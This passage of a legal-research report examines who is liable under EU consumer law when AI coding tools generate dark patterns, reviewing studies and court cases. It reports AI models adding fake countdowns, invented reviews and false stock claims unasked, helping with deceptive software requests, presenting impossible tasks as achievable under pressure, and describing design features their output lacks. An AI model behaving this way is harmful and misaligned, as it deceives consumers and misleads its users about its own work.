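# Who is legally responsible when AI coding tools produce unlawful dark patterns?

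## Dark patterns, AI coding tools and the companies involved

Dark patterns, also called deceptive designs, are interface designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct people so that they make choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a countdown clock with no real deadline and a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, when a person still had to design every such screen. AI coding tools, which write working code or whole websites from instructions in ordinary language, can now produce dark patterns that nobody asked for. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of the 1,080 online-shop components that four language models wrote for the study.

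Three companies are usually involved in such a page: a model developer that trained the language model, a tool provider that sells the coding tool running on it, and a deploying business, often a small one, that shows the finished page to consumers. If the page misleads somebody into paying for something, any of the three might in principle be held legally responsible. EU and US law offer several routes for pursuing each of them, some commonly used and others barely tried.

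### What counts as a dark pattern

Researchers and regulators have made many lists of dark patterns, often using different names for the same trick. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten of these lists into a three-level hierarchy of five broad families, 25 more specific approaches and 35 concrete devices. Chen and colleagues used that hierarchy to label their AI-written components, and each example here comes from their set.

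- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that the user gives up. A shopping cart offers no way to remove an item or reduce the quantity.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. A product list shows high star ratings but not how many people left them.
- Interface interference uses the layout to favour some actions over others or to keep relevant facts out of view. A membership form collects names and email addresses without explaining what the shop will do with them.
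- Forced action makes the user do something extra in order to carry on. A membership form opens over the page once the user has put something in the cart, and it has no close button.
- Social engineering plays on social pressure and common biases. A cancellation page dwells on the benefits the member is about to lose.

Some of these may irritate customers but are unlikely to lead to a court case. Chen and colleagues also counted button colours as interface interference where the model explained that it had picked red to "create urgency", but a regulator seems unlikely to bring a case over a red button alone. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a law firm's commentary, argues that if every technique that promotes a certain consumer behaviour were unlawful, ordinary advertising and special offers would be unlawful too.

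Researchers' use of the label "dark pattern" describes a design without settling whether it is legal. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that EU law has no general definition of a dark pattern that applies beyond online platforms. Another firm, Goodwin (2025), points out that the various EU acts use different verbs for the wrong: coerce, deceive, manipulate, subvert, materially distort. A court or regulator will ask whether a statement on the page is false, whether the consumer really agreed to a charge, and whether the design was likely to change a decision. The same design element can be lawful or unlawful depending on the facts. Gray and colleagues use the label "countdown timer" only for a clock that is fake, disappears or resets itself. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on new consumer rules was broader, listing pressure from countdown timers even when the offer really does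 expire.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether a dark pattern requires intent, which matters a good deal when software wrote the page. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes deceptive patterns from merely bad design by whether the designer meant to deceive. Osborne Clarke similarly says that words like "tricking" and "steering" imply a conscious decision by the business, which is difficult to prove. Gray and colleagues define dark patterns regardless of the designer's intent. If intent is required, a page that misleads without anyone having asked for that would count as bad design rather than a dark pattern.

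Lawmakers have mostly sided with Gray and colleagues. A comparison of definitions by the Dutch consumer authority ACM (2023) includes California's privacy rules, which apply "regardless of a business's intent", and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers practices that distort choices "either purposefully or in effect". The Commission proposed another regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its Article 10 would likewise use a test of probable effect, prohibiting interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, add that an annex would list patterns banned in all circumstances, and that the Commission could later extend the list. The European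 Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

### From the model to the consumer's screen

"Vibe coding" means describing a website in loose, everyday language and letting a model build it. For *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 written sources and spent a week building sites with six popular tools to learn how vibe coding works for people who cannot code. The user picks a tool and describes the site. The model writes the code, the tool shows a live preview, and the user asks for changes until the result looks right. The user then publishes the site, which some tools let them do directly.

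The model makes most of the design decisions after the user submits a request and before the preview appears. A request such as "a playful website appealing to children" leaves nearly everything open, so the model supplies the layout, colours, wording and technical structure. Shin and colleagues record only one of the six tools, Replit, as prompting users for a specification when their request was too short. Users tend to accept the result without trying to understand it.

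In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a 2026 workshop paper, Lin suggests that models fill those gaps with dark patterns because they learn from a web already full of manipulative design and come to treat it as standard. That is plausible, but the paper proposes an audit and reports no results yet.

The parties along this chain control different things and, just as important for liability, see different things.

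| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, tests before release, terms of use | The model's behaviour in tests; requests that pass through its servers, within its privacy terms | The live page; the shop's real stock and deadlines |
| Tool provider | Choice of model, system prompt, templates and defaults, automatic checks | The request, the code and the preview | Whether the shop's claims are true |
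| Deploying business | The request, the revisions, the decision to publish | The page as it appears; its own stock, prices and deadlines | The system prompt; what the code does, unless someone there can read it |
| Consumer | Whether to buy | The page | Everything behind it |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the tool provider gives the model before the user's request arrives, and it applies to every customer of the tool. When Chen and colleagues included sales targets such as "Maximize conversion rate" in the system prompt, the share of components with dark patterns went up. A tool provider can therefore change what the tool produces for thousands of shops with a few lines of text that those shops never read.

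Real arrangements are often more complicated than the table. With ChatGPT Canvas, Gemini Canvas and Claude Artifacts, the company that trained the model also sells the tool, so it has both sets of controls and can see both ends of the process. Specialised builders such as Lovable commonly run on models that other companies trained. If the builder instead downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer sees none of the requests.

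The type of tool also matters. Cursor, a coding assistant for programmers, works inside an existing codebase, and its typical user can read the code it writes. No-code builders such as Framer AI manage all of the page structure and interaction logic, and most of their users cannot read the code.

Sometimes a web agency writes the request, reviews the result and hands the site to its client, who may not know that a model wrote it. Agencies have the professional experience to recognise a fake timer, so they cannot plead ignorance as easily.

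Some tool providers, such as Vercel, which sells the builder v0, also host their customers' websites. A provider that hosts the finished site can inspect the live page and take it down, whereas one that only exports code has no control over the page once the customer has taken the code elsewhere.

### A subscription page that nobody checked

Suppose a two-person shop wants to sell by subscription. One of the owners asks an app builder, which runs on another company's model, for a subscription page "optimised for conversion", meaning one that turns more visitors into paying customers. The owner does not ask for anything deceptive. Lin proposes almost the same wording to test ordinary business use, and a separate "adversarial" prompt for someone who openly wants to make cancelling difficult.

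The builder returns a page with four features that the owner did not mention. A countdown shows that the offer is about to end, but it restarts whenever the visitor reloads the page. A line beside the price reads "only 3 left", although the model has no information about the shop's stock. The annual plan is selected by default. The cancellation link is in small grey type at the bottom of an account page, several clicks from anywhere a customer would look for it.

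In Gray and colleagues' terms, the countdown and the stock claim are social engineering. The preselected plan is "pressured selling", a form of interface interference. The buried cancel link is a "roach motel", a form of obstruction in which a service is easy to get into and difficult to get out of.

The owners look at the preview, like it and publish. Nobody asked for the four features and nobody checked for them.

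Someone could have noticed these dark patterns. Either owner might have spotted the preselected plan, which was in plain view. The countdown is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary clock in a preview until the page is reloaded, but anyone reading the code would find an instruction to restart it each time the page loads. For the stock claim, only the owners know that their shelves are full, but the tool provider's software could have detected that the "3" was plain text with no connection to any stock record. The problem with the cancel link is easy to miss because people testing a new sales page try to buy something and rarely try to cancel. Chen and colleagues make the related observation that users have to know what information to expect before they can notice that a page omits it.

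### Kinds of liability

A customer who wanted one month of the shop's product now pays for a year. Who, if anyone, is legally responsible for that depends on a few distinctions that recur in every area of law involved.

Direct liability is liability for one's own breach. The shop is the obvious candidate because it published the page and took the money. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's breach, based on having helped to bring it about or supplied the means. A claim that the tool provider is liable for the shop's deception would be secondary, and such claims often depend on what the provider knew. A provider can also be directly liable for its own conduct, for instance if it advertised that its pages comply with consumer law when they do not.

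Fault-based liability requires a claimant or regulator to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. The owners would say that they never wanted a fake countdown, and the other side would answer that publishing a sales page without testing it is careless. Under strict liability, neither intent nor carelessness has to be proved, and the owners' good faith matters at most to the size of the penalty. A claimant may still have to prove that the product was defective or that the page caused the loss.

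Small traders are not exempt from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general ban on unfair treatment of consumers since 2005. It covers "all types of traders", including those outside the EU who target consumers there, according to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

A public authority imposes a regulatory fine to punish and deter. The money normally goes to the state, and the authority often does not have to show that any particular customer lost anything. The maximum fine frequently depends on turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that, under the DFA proposal, the Commission could fine a business up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for the largest cross-border infringements, while national authorities in coordinated cases would keep maximum fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

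Private damages go to the people who lost money, who generally have to prove their loss and its cause. Suppose the annual plan costs €120 and a single month costs €12. A customer who wanted one month and got no use from the rest loses €108, and 300 such customers lose €32,400. For a shop with a yearly turnover of €200,000, a fine capped at 4% of turnover could not exceed €8,000, so the shop could owe more in damages than in fines. But very few people go to court over €108, so the shop keeps most of the €32,400 unless a consumer association or a class action combines the claims.

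## How often coding models write dark patterns, and what changes the rate

Volunteers have produced web pages very like that of the invented two-person shop with the restarting countdown. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT. Every finished page contained at least one dark pattern, although nobody had requested any. Fast Company Middle East quotes Colin Gray, who led the work on the taxonomy of dark patterns, as calling the study "one of the first to provide evidence" that generative AI tools can introduce such designs.

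### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

The participants knew some HTML and JavaScript and used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Half built a product overview for a shop that sold well-known brands alongside its own sneaker. The other half built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice for a version that would sell more of the shop's own sneaker or bring in more subscribers.

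These requests had to be neutral, which left the design decisions to ChatGPT. Krauß and colleagues excluded any session in which the participant named a design element such as a button, told ChatGPT to enlarge or move something, or used a word like "force".

Only 6 of the 20 pages contained a dark pattern in their first version. After two rounds of requests to ChatGPT for more sales or sign-ups, all 20 did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 18 invented discounts, 11 testimonials from invented customers, 11 time-limited offers and 7 low-stock messages. The well-known result that every page had a dark pattern therefore applies only to the revised pages. The experiment had no comparison group with two rounds of requests for some other change, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the sales goal and how much from repeated revision.

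ChatGPT gave almost no warning. In one session it suggested pre-ticking the newsletter box and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". In another it advised replacing the made-up review text with real customer feedback, "if available".

The participants were not much more alert. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied or very satisfied with the result. When the researchers asked directly about the morality of the design, four raised concerns, mostly about fake reviews and false urgency. One participant thought the design was fair but noted that it "invents fake reviews". Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that people may care less about a shop they know is fictitious. Even so, although the participants had written the prompts themselves, 17 said that the person who writes the prompts should be responsible for the consequences.

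In a small follow-up, the researchers gave the prompts from five of the sessions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages had two to six dark patterns and Gemini's had zero to two, while ChatGPT's had ranged from one to nine. Gemini's count was low partly because it sometimes described changes without making them. Claude gave the study's only explicit warning about law and ethics, but in the same reply it supplied what it called "several aggressive tactics". Five sessions are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that the problem was not limited to ChatGPT.

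### A thousand shop components

Chen and colleagues replaced the volunteers with fixed prompts so they could vary one thing at a time. They had four models write 15 common parts of an online shop, from the search panel to the membership cancellation form, under three versions of the system prompt. The baseline version contained nothing about anyone's interests. The business version added nine sales targets, such as maximising revenue and time on the site, and the user version added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback. Six runs of every combination produced the 1,080 components.

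Each model also had to explain why the component looked as it did, what would make it appear and what a user could do with it. Annotators trained in interaction design then labelled everything by hand, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. They disagreed a lot at first, but after they tightened their definitions, agreement averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

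Of all the components, 55.8% had at least one dark pattern and 30.6% had two or more. The rate depended heavily on what the model was building.

| What varied | Share of components with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|
| Component | Search panel 5.6%; order tracking 6.9%; account creation 81.9%; membership cancellation 81.9%; membership sign-up 95.8%; banner with current deals 100% |
| System prompt | Usability rules 46.7%; nothing added 52.5%; sales targets 68.3% |
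| Model | DeepSeek-V3 46.3%; GPT-4.1 55.9%; Grok 3 Beta 60.4%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.7% |

Sales targets raised the rate of dark patterns by 15.8 percentage points over the baseline, far too large a difference to be chance. The usability rules lowered it by 5.8 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower rate than Grok and Gemini, the only statistically reliable difference among the models.

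Sales targets also increased the number of dark patterns per component. The total rose from 294 at baseline to 504, and most of the additional instances were interface interference, mainly involving colour, prominence and missing information.

Interface interference made up 63.2% of all instances in the first study. Roughly a fifth of all instances were colour choices described in the model's output as a way to influence the customer. Among the more serious instances, some cancellation forms offered only a "Pause Membership" button, so members could not cancel, and about two thirds of the membership sign-up forms collected personal details without a privacy policy.

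### Why models add them unasked

Krauß and colleagues, like Lin, argue that models pick up dark patterns from the web. They cite Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, who crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on at least 11.1% of them.

Coding models don't seem to simply copy the dark patterns they have seen, since Chen and colleagues found that they use a very different mix from human designers. Social engineering, such as low-stock messages and claims about what other customers are buying, accounted for 91.0% of the dark patterns in Mathur's crawl of human designers' work but only 14.0% of those in the AI-written components. Interface interference accounted for 5.6% in the crawl and 63.2% in the components.

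Some of that gap probably comes from the method. Chen and colleagues consulted the models' own explanations, which added many colour choices to the count. They also tested isolated components, which leave little room for testimonials. In the whole pages that Krauß and colleagues collected, social engineering was the most common family, as it is on human-made sites. Imitation therefore remains a plausible cause, though none of these studies examined the training data.

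Sales goals are a better-documented cause, since Chen and colleagues showed their effect in a controlled comparison of system prompts. In Krauß and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT's replies made the connection explicit, and one offered to use "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". The model also had no real reviews, discounts or stock figures to use, because the shop did not exist, so it could only leave them out or invent them. A model that gets a one-line request from a real shop owner is in much the same position.

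Training a model directly on sales results could make it write dark patterns more often. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with sales pitches instead of web pages. Two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote competing pitches for products listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained them on the reasons the customers gave.

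Under the second method, the Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of contests. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0% but only about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. The abstract pairs the 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but according to the paper's tables the 6.3% belongs to the first method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. Sales and misrepresentation rose together less clearly in the Qwen model. Under the first method, its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales barely changed.

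El and Zou report that misrepresentation rose even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. A tool provider that trained its model to favor the generated pages that sold best would create a similar pressure to misrepresent. The experiment is not evidence that any provider does this.

### Instructions, repairs and explanations

Because the usability rules had so little effect, Chen and colleagues ran a second study of three other additions to the system prompt. The first was a one-sentence instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second listed six things that count as deception, such as hiding information that could influence a decision. The third listed twelve human values to respect, including users' economic interests, privacy, autonomy and informed consent. The researchers tested these on six components with the best and worst models from the first study,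 and compared the 216 new components with the matching ones from that study.

| Addition to the system prompt | Both models (of 72) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| Usability rules | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| One-sentence ban | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| Definition of deception | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

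The prompt with the list of values had the lowest rate of dark patterns, 15.3 points below the baseline. But the differences among the five conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so there is reason for some caution about the paper's description of this prompt as the most effective. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's did not change.

We can only guess why values might work better than a ban. Chen and colleagues point to the models' explanations, where informed consent appears as a reason to label a button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". The list of values was also the longest of the additions and the only one that required the design to disclose what personal information it collects and shares. That requirement may have led to fewer forms without a privacy policy.

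Another approach is to let the model write without restrictions and then ask it to remove any dark patterns. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, built 26 test pages, most with dark patterns, and told GPT-4o to "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back for further rounds and repeated the whole process five times.

After three rounds, which worked best, GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%, but it had broken the page in 16%. With a more detailed prompt containing twelve extra rules, it removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and serious errors fell to 3%.

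Some repairs were themselves deceptive. GPT-4o would remove wording that shamed customers for declining, then grey out the decline button. It also inverted the meaning of a checkbox. More than once, it added that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which nothing on the original page supported. If the two-person shop's annual plan cannot be cancelled early, such a repair would add a false statement to the page.

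Schäfer and colleagues also left out most forms of obstruction, sneaking and forced action, because rewriting the visible page often cannot fix them. For example, a clearer cancel button is of little use if the shop has no working cancellation process.

Chen and colleagues recommend that tools explain their design choices so that users can judge them. That would help only if the explanations were accurate, and *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) found that they often are not. The researchers gave 24 tasks to five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt) and checked every concrete design claim against the delivered interface. The average score was 0.75, where 1 means that the interface contains everything the tool described. The average fell to 0.66 for tasks that depended on how the interface behaves, such as a booking process.

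The study suggests that an owner who reads that members can cancel easily should still try cancelling, although it did not look for dark patterns.

### What the figures leave open

The 55.8% is the share of components that match a research taxonomy, and the share that would break the law is unknown. A red button chosen to "create urgency" counts as much towards that figure as a cancellation form with no way to cancel. A missing privacy policy is a potential legal problem, but a finished site might link to one in its footer. Krauß and colleagues identified fake reviews that, in their view, violate EU law and OpenAI's usage policies, but they did not count how many of the 20 pages would be unlawful if published.

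Chen and colleagues' components also had no real shop behind them, so nobody could check a claim such as "only 3 left". They had no JavaScript either, so the data could not include a countdown that restarts on every reload, and the study may understate the problem in this respect.

The measured rate of dark patterns may also be too high in one respect. The annotators relied on the models' explanations to decide, for instance, whether a sign-up form would interrupt a customer in the middle of a purchase. If those explanations were as unreliable as the ones Imteyaz and colleagues checked, some of the labels describe behaviour that the finished site would not have had.

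The measured rate also depends on how strictly researchers label designs. Krauß and colleagues found dark patterns in 30% of whole pages before anyone had asked for more sales, while Chen and colleagues found them in 52.5% of single components under their baseline prompt. A whole page would normally offer more opportunities for dark patterns than a single component, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of components and the labelling of colours and triggers. Neither figure is a safe estimate for AI-written shops in general.

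Newer models have since replaced all those in the two experiments, and no published audit seems to have repeated either experiment on the models of 2026. The nearest substitute is *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests deception in software work generally. Seven recent models received explicit requests to mislead somebody, for example by inventing test results or hiding a security flaw. When the user neither offered a reward nor applied pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 helped with none of the requests, GPT-5.5 with 44%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 98% and Kimi K2.6 with 99%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor, V3, had written the fewest dark patterns in Chen and colleagues' study, so a good result for one version on one test is evidently a poor guide to how the next version will do on a different test.

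Liu and colleagues also set tasks that were impossible as stated, without asking for deception, and counted how often a model recognised the problem but presented the task as achievable anyway. This is closer to the situation of the two-person shop, whose owners never asked for a trick. GPT-5.5 misrepresented the task in 2.5% of cases under neutral conditions and in 55% when the user added pressure, such as a warning about the consequences of failure. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 4% throughout. None of the tasks involved a consumer interface, so these rates don't measure how often models write dark patterns, but they do show that recent models differ greatly and that user pressure can still easily lead some of them to deceive.

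Testing complete websites is feasible. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had current coding agents build 90 sites from start to finish and checked whether people with disabilities could use them. None was fully accessible, and they averaged about 80 faulty elements each. Giving the agents extra accessibility instructions fixed some problems and caused new ones, much as GPT-4o's repairs did.

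Lin's proposed audit would do something similar for dark patterns, using 600 designs from three types of tool. Software would flag suspicious features, such as low-contrast text or an "accept" button much larger than "decline", and people would review them. Each confirmed dark pattern would receive a severity weight: 1 for emotional pressure, 3 for obstruction or hidden terms, and 5 for direct financial harm or a serious privacy violation. A tool's score would be the sum of these weights. Ten screens that shame the customer for declining would count the same as two free trials that turn into paid subscriptions without warning. The weights are a judgment call, but this score would reflect a regulator's concerns better than a simple count does.

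### Who can lower the rate

The tool provider controls whether the system prompt includes sales targets, the setting with the clearest measured effect on dark patterns. Removing the targets costs nothing, and in Chen and colleagues' first study, 52.5% of components contained dark patterns without them, compared with 68.3% with them. A provider can also add protective instructions, choose a better model, or run a repair step before the customer sees the page. Because the risk is concentrated in deal banners and membership forms, it could reserve the more expensive checks for those components. Chen and colleagues suggest warnings and checklists for them.

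Filtering customers' requests looks less promising. The better of the two filters Liu and colleagues tested caught 44% of the openly deceptive requests in English but also blocked 13% of harmless ones. Filters also have nothing deceptive to detect in a request for a page "optimised for conversion".

How much a tool provider can achieve with instructions depends on the model developer. The same list of values halved Gemini's count but did not change DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues found similar differences when they added an honesty instruction to four models. On average, the models helped with 40% of deceptive requests, down from 79%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount. Kimi K2.6, however, still helped in 83% of cases. A provider that builds on a model like that cannot fix the problem by adding a short instruction. The near-zero rates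 of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that a developer can do much better before a provider adds any instructions, at least where the deception is explicit.

The deploying business has some influence over the rate through its own requests. It can stop asking for ever more sign-ups, and it can type "make that less manipulative" as easily as a researcher can. But most of Krauß and colleagues' participants saw nothing that needed changing, and they had more technical knowledge than many shop owners. The business is better placed to catch false claims about its own stock and discounts.

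It is still unknown how well a model follows a tool provider's system prompt to respect consumers when the customer then asks for more conversions. This case matters most for the two-person shop, but none of these experiments tested it. Chen and colleagues kept the user's request neutral throughout, and Krauß and colleagues used ChatGPT without modifying it.

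## EU consumer law: the liability of the business that runs the interface

In the EU, the two-person shop is the easiest of the three companies to hold responsible for its page. The main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which each member state has written into its own law. The Consumer Rights Directive adds specific rules about ordering and withdrawing from a contract. It is much less clear whether either directive applies to the company that supplied the coding tool.

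### How the unfairness test works

The UCPD applies to traders' conduct towards consumers. Article 2 defines a trader as any person or company acting for purposes relating to its trade, business, craft or profession, and adds "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". A shop that sells subscriptions for profit is a trader, but someone who vibe-codes a page to sell their old clothes might not be. In *Kamenova* (2018), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a woman with eight sale listings on a website was not a trader merely because of those listings. The national court had to consider factors such as whether she sold regularly and for profit.

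The law also requires a commercial practice, meaning an act, omission or statement by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". Wording, layout and default settings all count. Practices after the sale count too, so the cancellation page is covered.

A regulator applying the directive will normally start with the prohibition that requires the least proof, which is the Annex I blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If nothing on the list fits, Articles 6 and 7 prohibit misleading conduct, and Articles 8 and 9 prohibit aggressive conduct. Article 5 has a general clause for practices that fit none of these descriptions. Osborne Clarke names the blacklist and Articles 6 to 9 as the parts of the directive most relevant to dark patterns.

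A page is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive even if every fact on it is correct. It can also mislead by omitting or obscuring something the consumer needs to know. Conduct is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. In both cases, the practice must be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

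In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about an advertised laptop that was not in stock, the Court read "transactional decision" broadly, holding that it includes even the decision to enter a shop. By the same reasoning, a fake countdown could break the law by persuading someone to start the checkout, whether or not they finish it.

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. That weakens a business's argument that such a consumer would notice that the annual plan was already selected. The authority must still show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, and pointing to a documented bias is not enough.

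The general clause also has an element of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that one may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission wrote that this standard requires traders to take appropriate measures so that their interfaces do not distort consumers' decisions. The guidance is not binding, and "appropriate measures" is vague for a business whose owners cannot read the code. In a May 2026 brief on the DSA Observatory's website, some scholars asked the Commission to adopt a stricter standard, "digital professional diligence", which a trader would breach by exploiting a digital asymmetry or vulnerability.

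### Why "the AI wrote it" is no defence

For most purposes, it does not matter whether the owners asked for the dark pattern or knew about it. Article 11 of the UCPD requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. Under the Commission's guidance, a dark pattern can breach the directive even if it is unintentional.

The closest precedent is *CHS Tour Services* (2013). An Austrian travel agency stated in its brochure that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. It had checked with the hotels and had their contractual promise, which they then broke. The Court held that a false statement that meets the conditions of Article 6 is misleading, without any need to prove a lack of professional diligence. The agency had taken much more care than our shop owners, who relied on a model that had no information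 about their stock.

Two years later, in *UPC Magyarország*, the Court considered a Hungarian cable company that had mistakenly given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so that he ended up paying two providers at once. The company argued that an isolated administrative error could not be a commercial practice. The Court disagreed and treated the absence of intent as irrelevant. It also rejected the argument that the customer could have found the right date himself.

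None of these cases involved generated text, but a German court has rejected automation as a defence in a different area of law. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled against a business-information website whose software had misread public notices and reported that a healthy company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The court held the operator directly responsible, even though no employee had been involved in the entry. A court would probably be no more lenient about a sales page.

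Fault still matters in a few places. Some blacklist entries refer to the trader's purpose. National law may also require fault before a consumer can claim damages. In Germany, for example, the business must have been at least negligent, as the shop's owners probably were. Article 13 directs authorities setting a fine to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, earlier infringements and anything the trader did to repair the harm. Owners who removed the countdown on the day of the first complaint could expect a lower fine.

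### The shop's four features

The restarting countdown is the clearest breach, and reloading the page is enough to prove that it restarts. Item 7 of the blacklist prohibits falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision". The owners would have a weak argument that they lacked this purpose, because a countdown beside a price has no other function and they asked for a page that would convert more visitors. Even if that argument succeeded, the clock would still be a false statement about the offer under Article 6, where purpose is irrelevant.

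"Only 3 left" is also false if the shop has plenty in stock, but the blacklist covers it less clearly. Item 7 is about limited time, although the Commission's guidance also applies it to false stock claims. Item 18 covers inaccurate information about the possibility of finding a product, but only if the trader intends the consumer to buy on worse terms than the market normally offers. A regulator would be safer relying on Article 6, which specifically covers a product's availability. Under Article 12, it can also require the shop to provide evidence for its factual claims, and the owners have none for this one.

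The preselected annual plan is harder to challenge. If the page clearly shows that the plan lasts a year and costs €120, it contains no false statement. Showing "€10 a month" in large type and the €120 charge in small type can mislead, however. The Court held this about a similar presentation in *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), where a television subscription had a monthly fee and a less prominent half-yearly one. If the price is presented clearly, the regulator has to rely on the general clause and show both a lack of diligence and a likely effect on the average consumer. A plainly labelled default that takes one click to change might well be allowed.

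Article 9 is the relevant provision for the buried cancellation link. It treats "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. Whether a given number of clicks is disproportionate is a matter of judgment. In 2022 Amazon agreed with the Commission and national authorities to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks, through a clear and prominent button. That was a negotiated commitment, so it does not establish a general two-click rule. A small grey link is also less of an obstacle than the series of screens that Prime members previously had to get through.

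National law can be stricter. Since July 2022, Germany has required most businesses that sell subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button that is permanently available and easy to reach. If the button is missing, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. A page without the button could therefore be plainly unlawful in Germany even if its legality is arguable in another member state.

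### Order buttons, paid extras and withdrawal

The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 sets rules that apply whether or not a practice is unfair. They matter for online shops written by AI because a model can easily produce an interface that breaks them but contains nothing a researcher would label a dark pattern.

Under Article 8, the button that places a paid order must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. The page must also show the main features of the product, the total price and the length of the contract immediately before the consumer orders. If the button's wording does not comply, the consumer is not bound by the contract. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), which concerned a hotel-booking site's button marked "complete booking" in German, the Court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the obligation to pay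 clear.

A label such as "Start my plan" would therefore put all the shop's revenue from the page at risk. A customer who paid €120 could argue there was never a binding contract, without mentioning the countdown. Mislabelling the button is also one of the few legal errors that a tool provider could eliminate almost completely, by setting a compliant label on every checkout button its software generates for EU customers.

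Article 22 lets consumers claim back an extra charge that a trader added through a default they had to reject, such as a preticked box. The rule covers payments on top of the price of the main product, such as those for insurance or gift wrapping. The shop's annual plan is the main product, so Article 22 probably does not cover it.

Consumers who buy online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. If the shop doesn't tell them about this right, the period grows by up to 12 months. Since 19 June 2026 the directive has also required an online withdrawal function that stays available throughout the withdrawal period. William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day (Part 1)* lists this "withdrawal button" among the year's changes. A model trained mostly on older websites could easily leave the button out, and neither owner would think to look for it.

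The withdrawal button does not replace a cancellation link. A customer who notices the annual plan after a week can use the button to get the money back, but by the third month it is normally too late if the shop gave the proper notice.

### Can the tool provider or model developer be a trader?

A tool provider is a trader towards any consumer who buys its software, but it would be responsible for the shop's page only if the page were the provider's own commercial practice or the provider were acting "in the name of or on behalf of" the shop.

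The argument that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers an app builder as well as the shop that hires it starts from two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *RLvS* (2013), about a German newspaper that had printed sponsored articles without labelling them as advertisements, the Court observed that one business may carry out commercial practices on behalf of another, and that in some situations a claimant can then rely on the directive against both. In *Tiketa* (2022), the Court read the similar definition of "trader" in the Consumer Rights Directive the same way, holding that a Lithuanian ticket seller could be a trader alongside the event organiser for whom it sold. On this argument, an app builder is in a similar position because it writes the shop's sales message for money and on the shop's instructions. If it also hosts the page, it delivers that message to each visitor.

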